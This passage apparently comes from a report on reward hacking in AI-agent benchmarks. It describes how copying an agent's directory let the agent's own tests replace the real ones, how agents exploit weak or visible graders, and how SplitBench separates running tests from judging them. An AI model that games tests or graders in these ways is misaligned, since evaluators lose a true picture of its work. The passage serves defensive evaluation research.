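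Separation cut the success of two of the three attackers by more than half when they had no hints, but it did little against attackers who could read the grader's code. The 82 to 95 percent figure is therefore best understood as the share of packages whose observed exploits would have disappeared, not the share that would have become safe.

The automatic separation also typically copied the agent's whole working directory into the grader's environment, and in one task this let the agent's own tests replace the real ones. In information-flow terms, separation removes most edges of the graph, and the remaining danger is in whatever still passes from the agent to the grader. The repairs came from a loop in which one language model attacked the task and another changed the grader or restricted what was passed to it. Each change had to leave known legitimate solutions working, and a fresh agent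 had to be able to solve the task without help.

A separate audit by Zeng and colleagues gives a better idea of how common exploitable tasks are. Three leading models looked for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without seeing the grader's code, and found them in 409 tasks (22 percent). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. These figures again measure exposure rather than use, since they count tasks with a fault that a determined agent can find.

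Even with a narrow handoff, if the grader has to run the agent's code, that code runs next to the tests and may influence what they report. Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results. It copies the agent's work into a fresh environment, sends it inputs and receives outputs. A trusted program elsewhere holds the expected answers and compares them with the outputs. If the agent's code takes over the whole test environment, it can return false outputs, but it can't read the expected answers there or declare that it has passed.

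The design resembles the snapshots in the corrected robot reward, which receives a few copied values and no reference to the simulator. In SplitBench, the agent can influence the judging program only through outputs of limited size, so an auditor has a short list of values to examine. The judging program must still parse those outputs carefully. In an early conversion of one task, it allocated memory based on a number supplied by the agent, and a very large number could have exhausted the host computer's memory.

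SplitBench could support 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, at a median cost of about $10 per task. It gave the same verdict as the original graders on 98.7 percent of agents' attempts. When agents that knew all of the grading code but not the expected answers attacked the converted tasks, SplitBench rejected 75 percent of the completed attacks.

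Houlamy and colleagues found no attack that succeeded because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most successful attacks exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks, so the agent's output passed the tests without solving the problem. Such output follows the endorsed route from the agent to the grader, and stopping it requires better tests.
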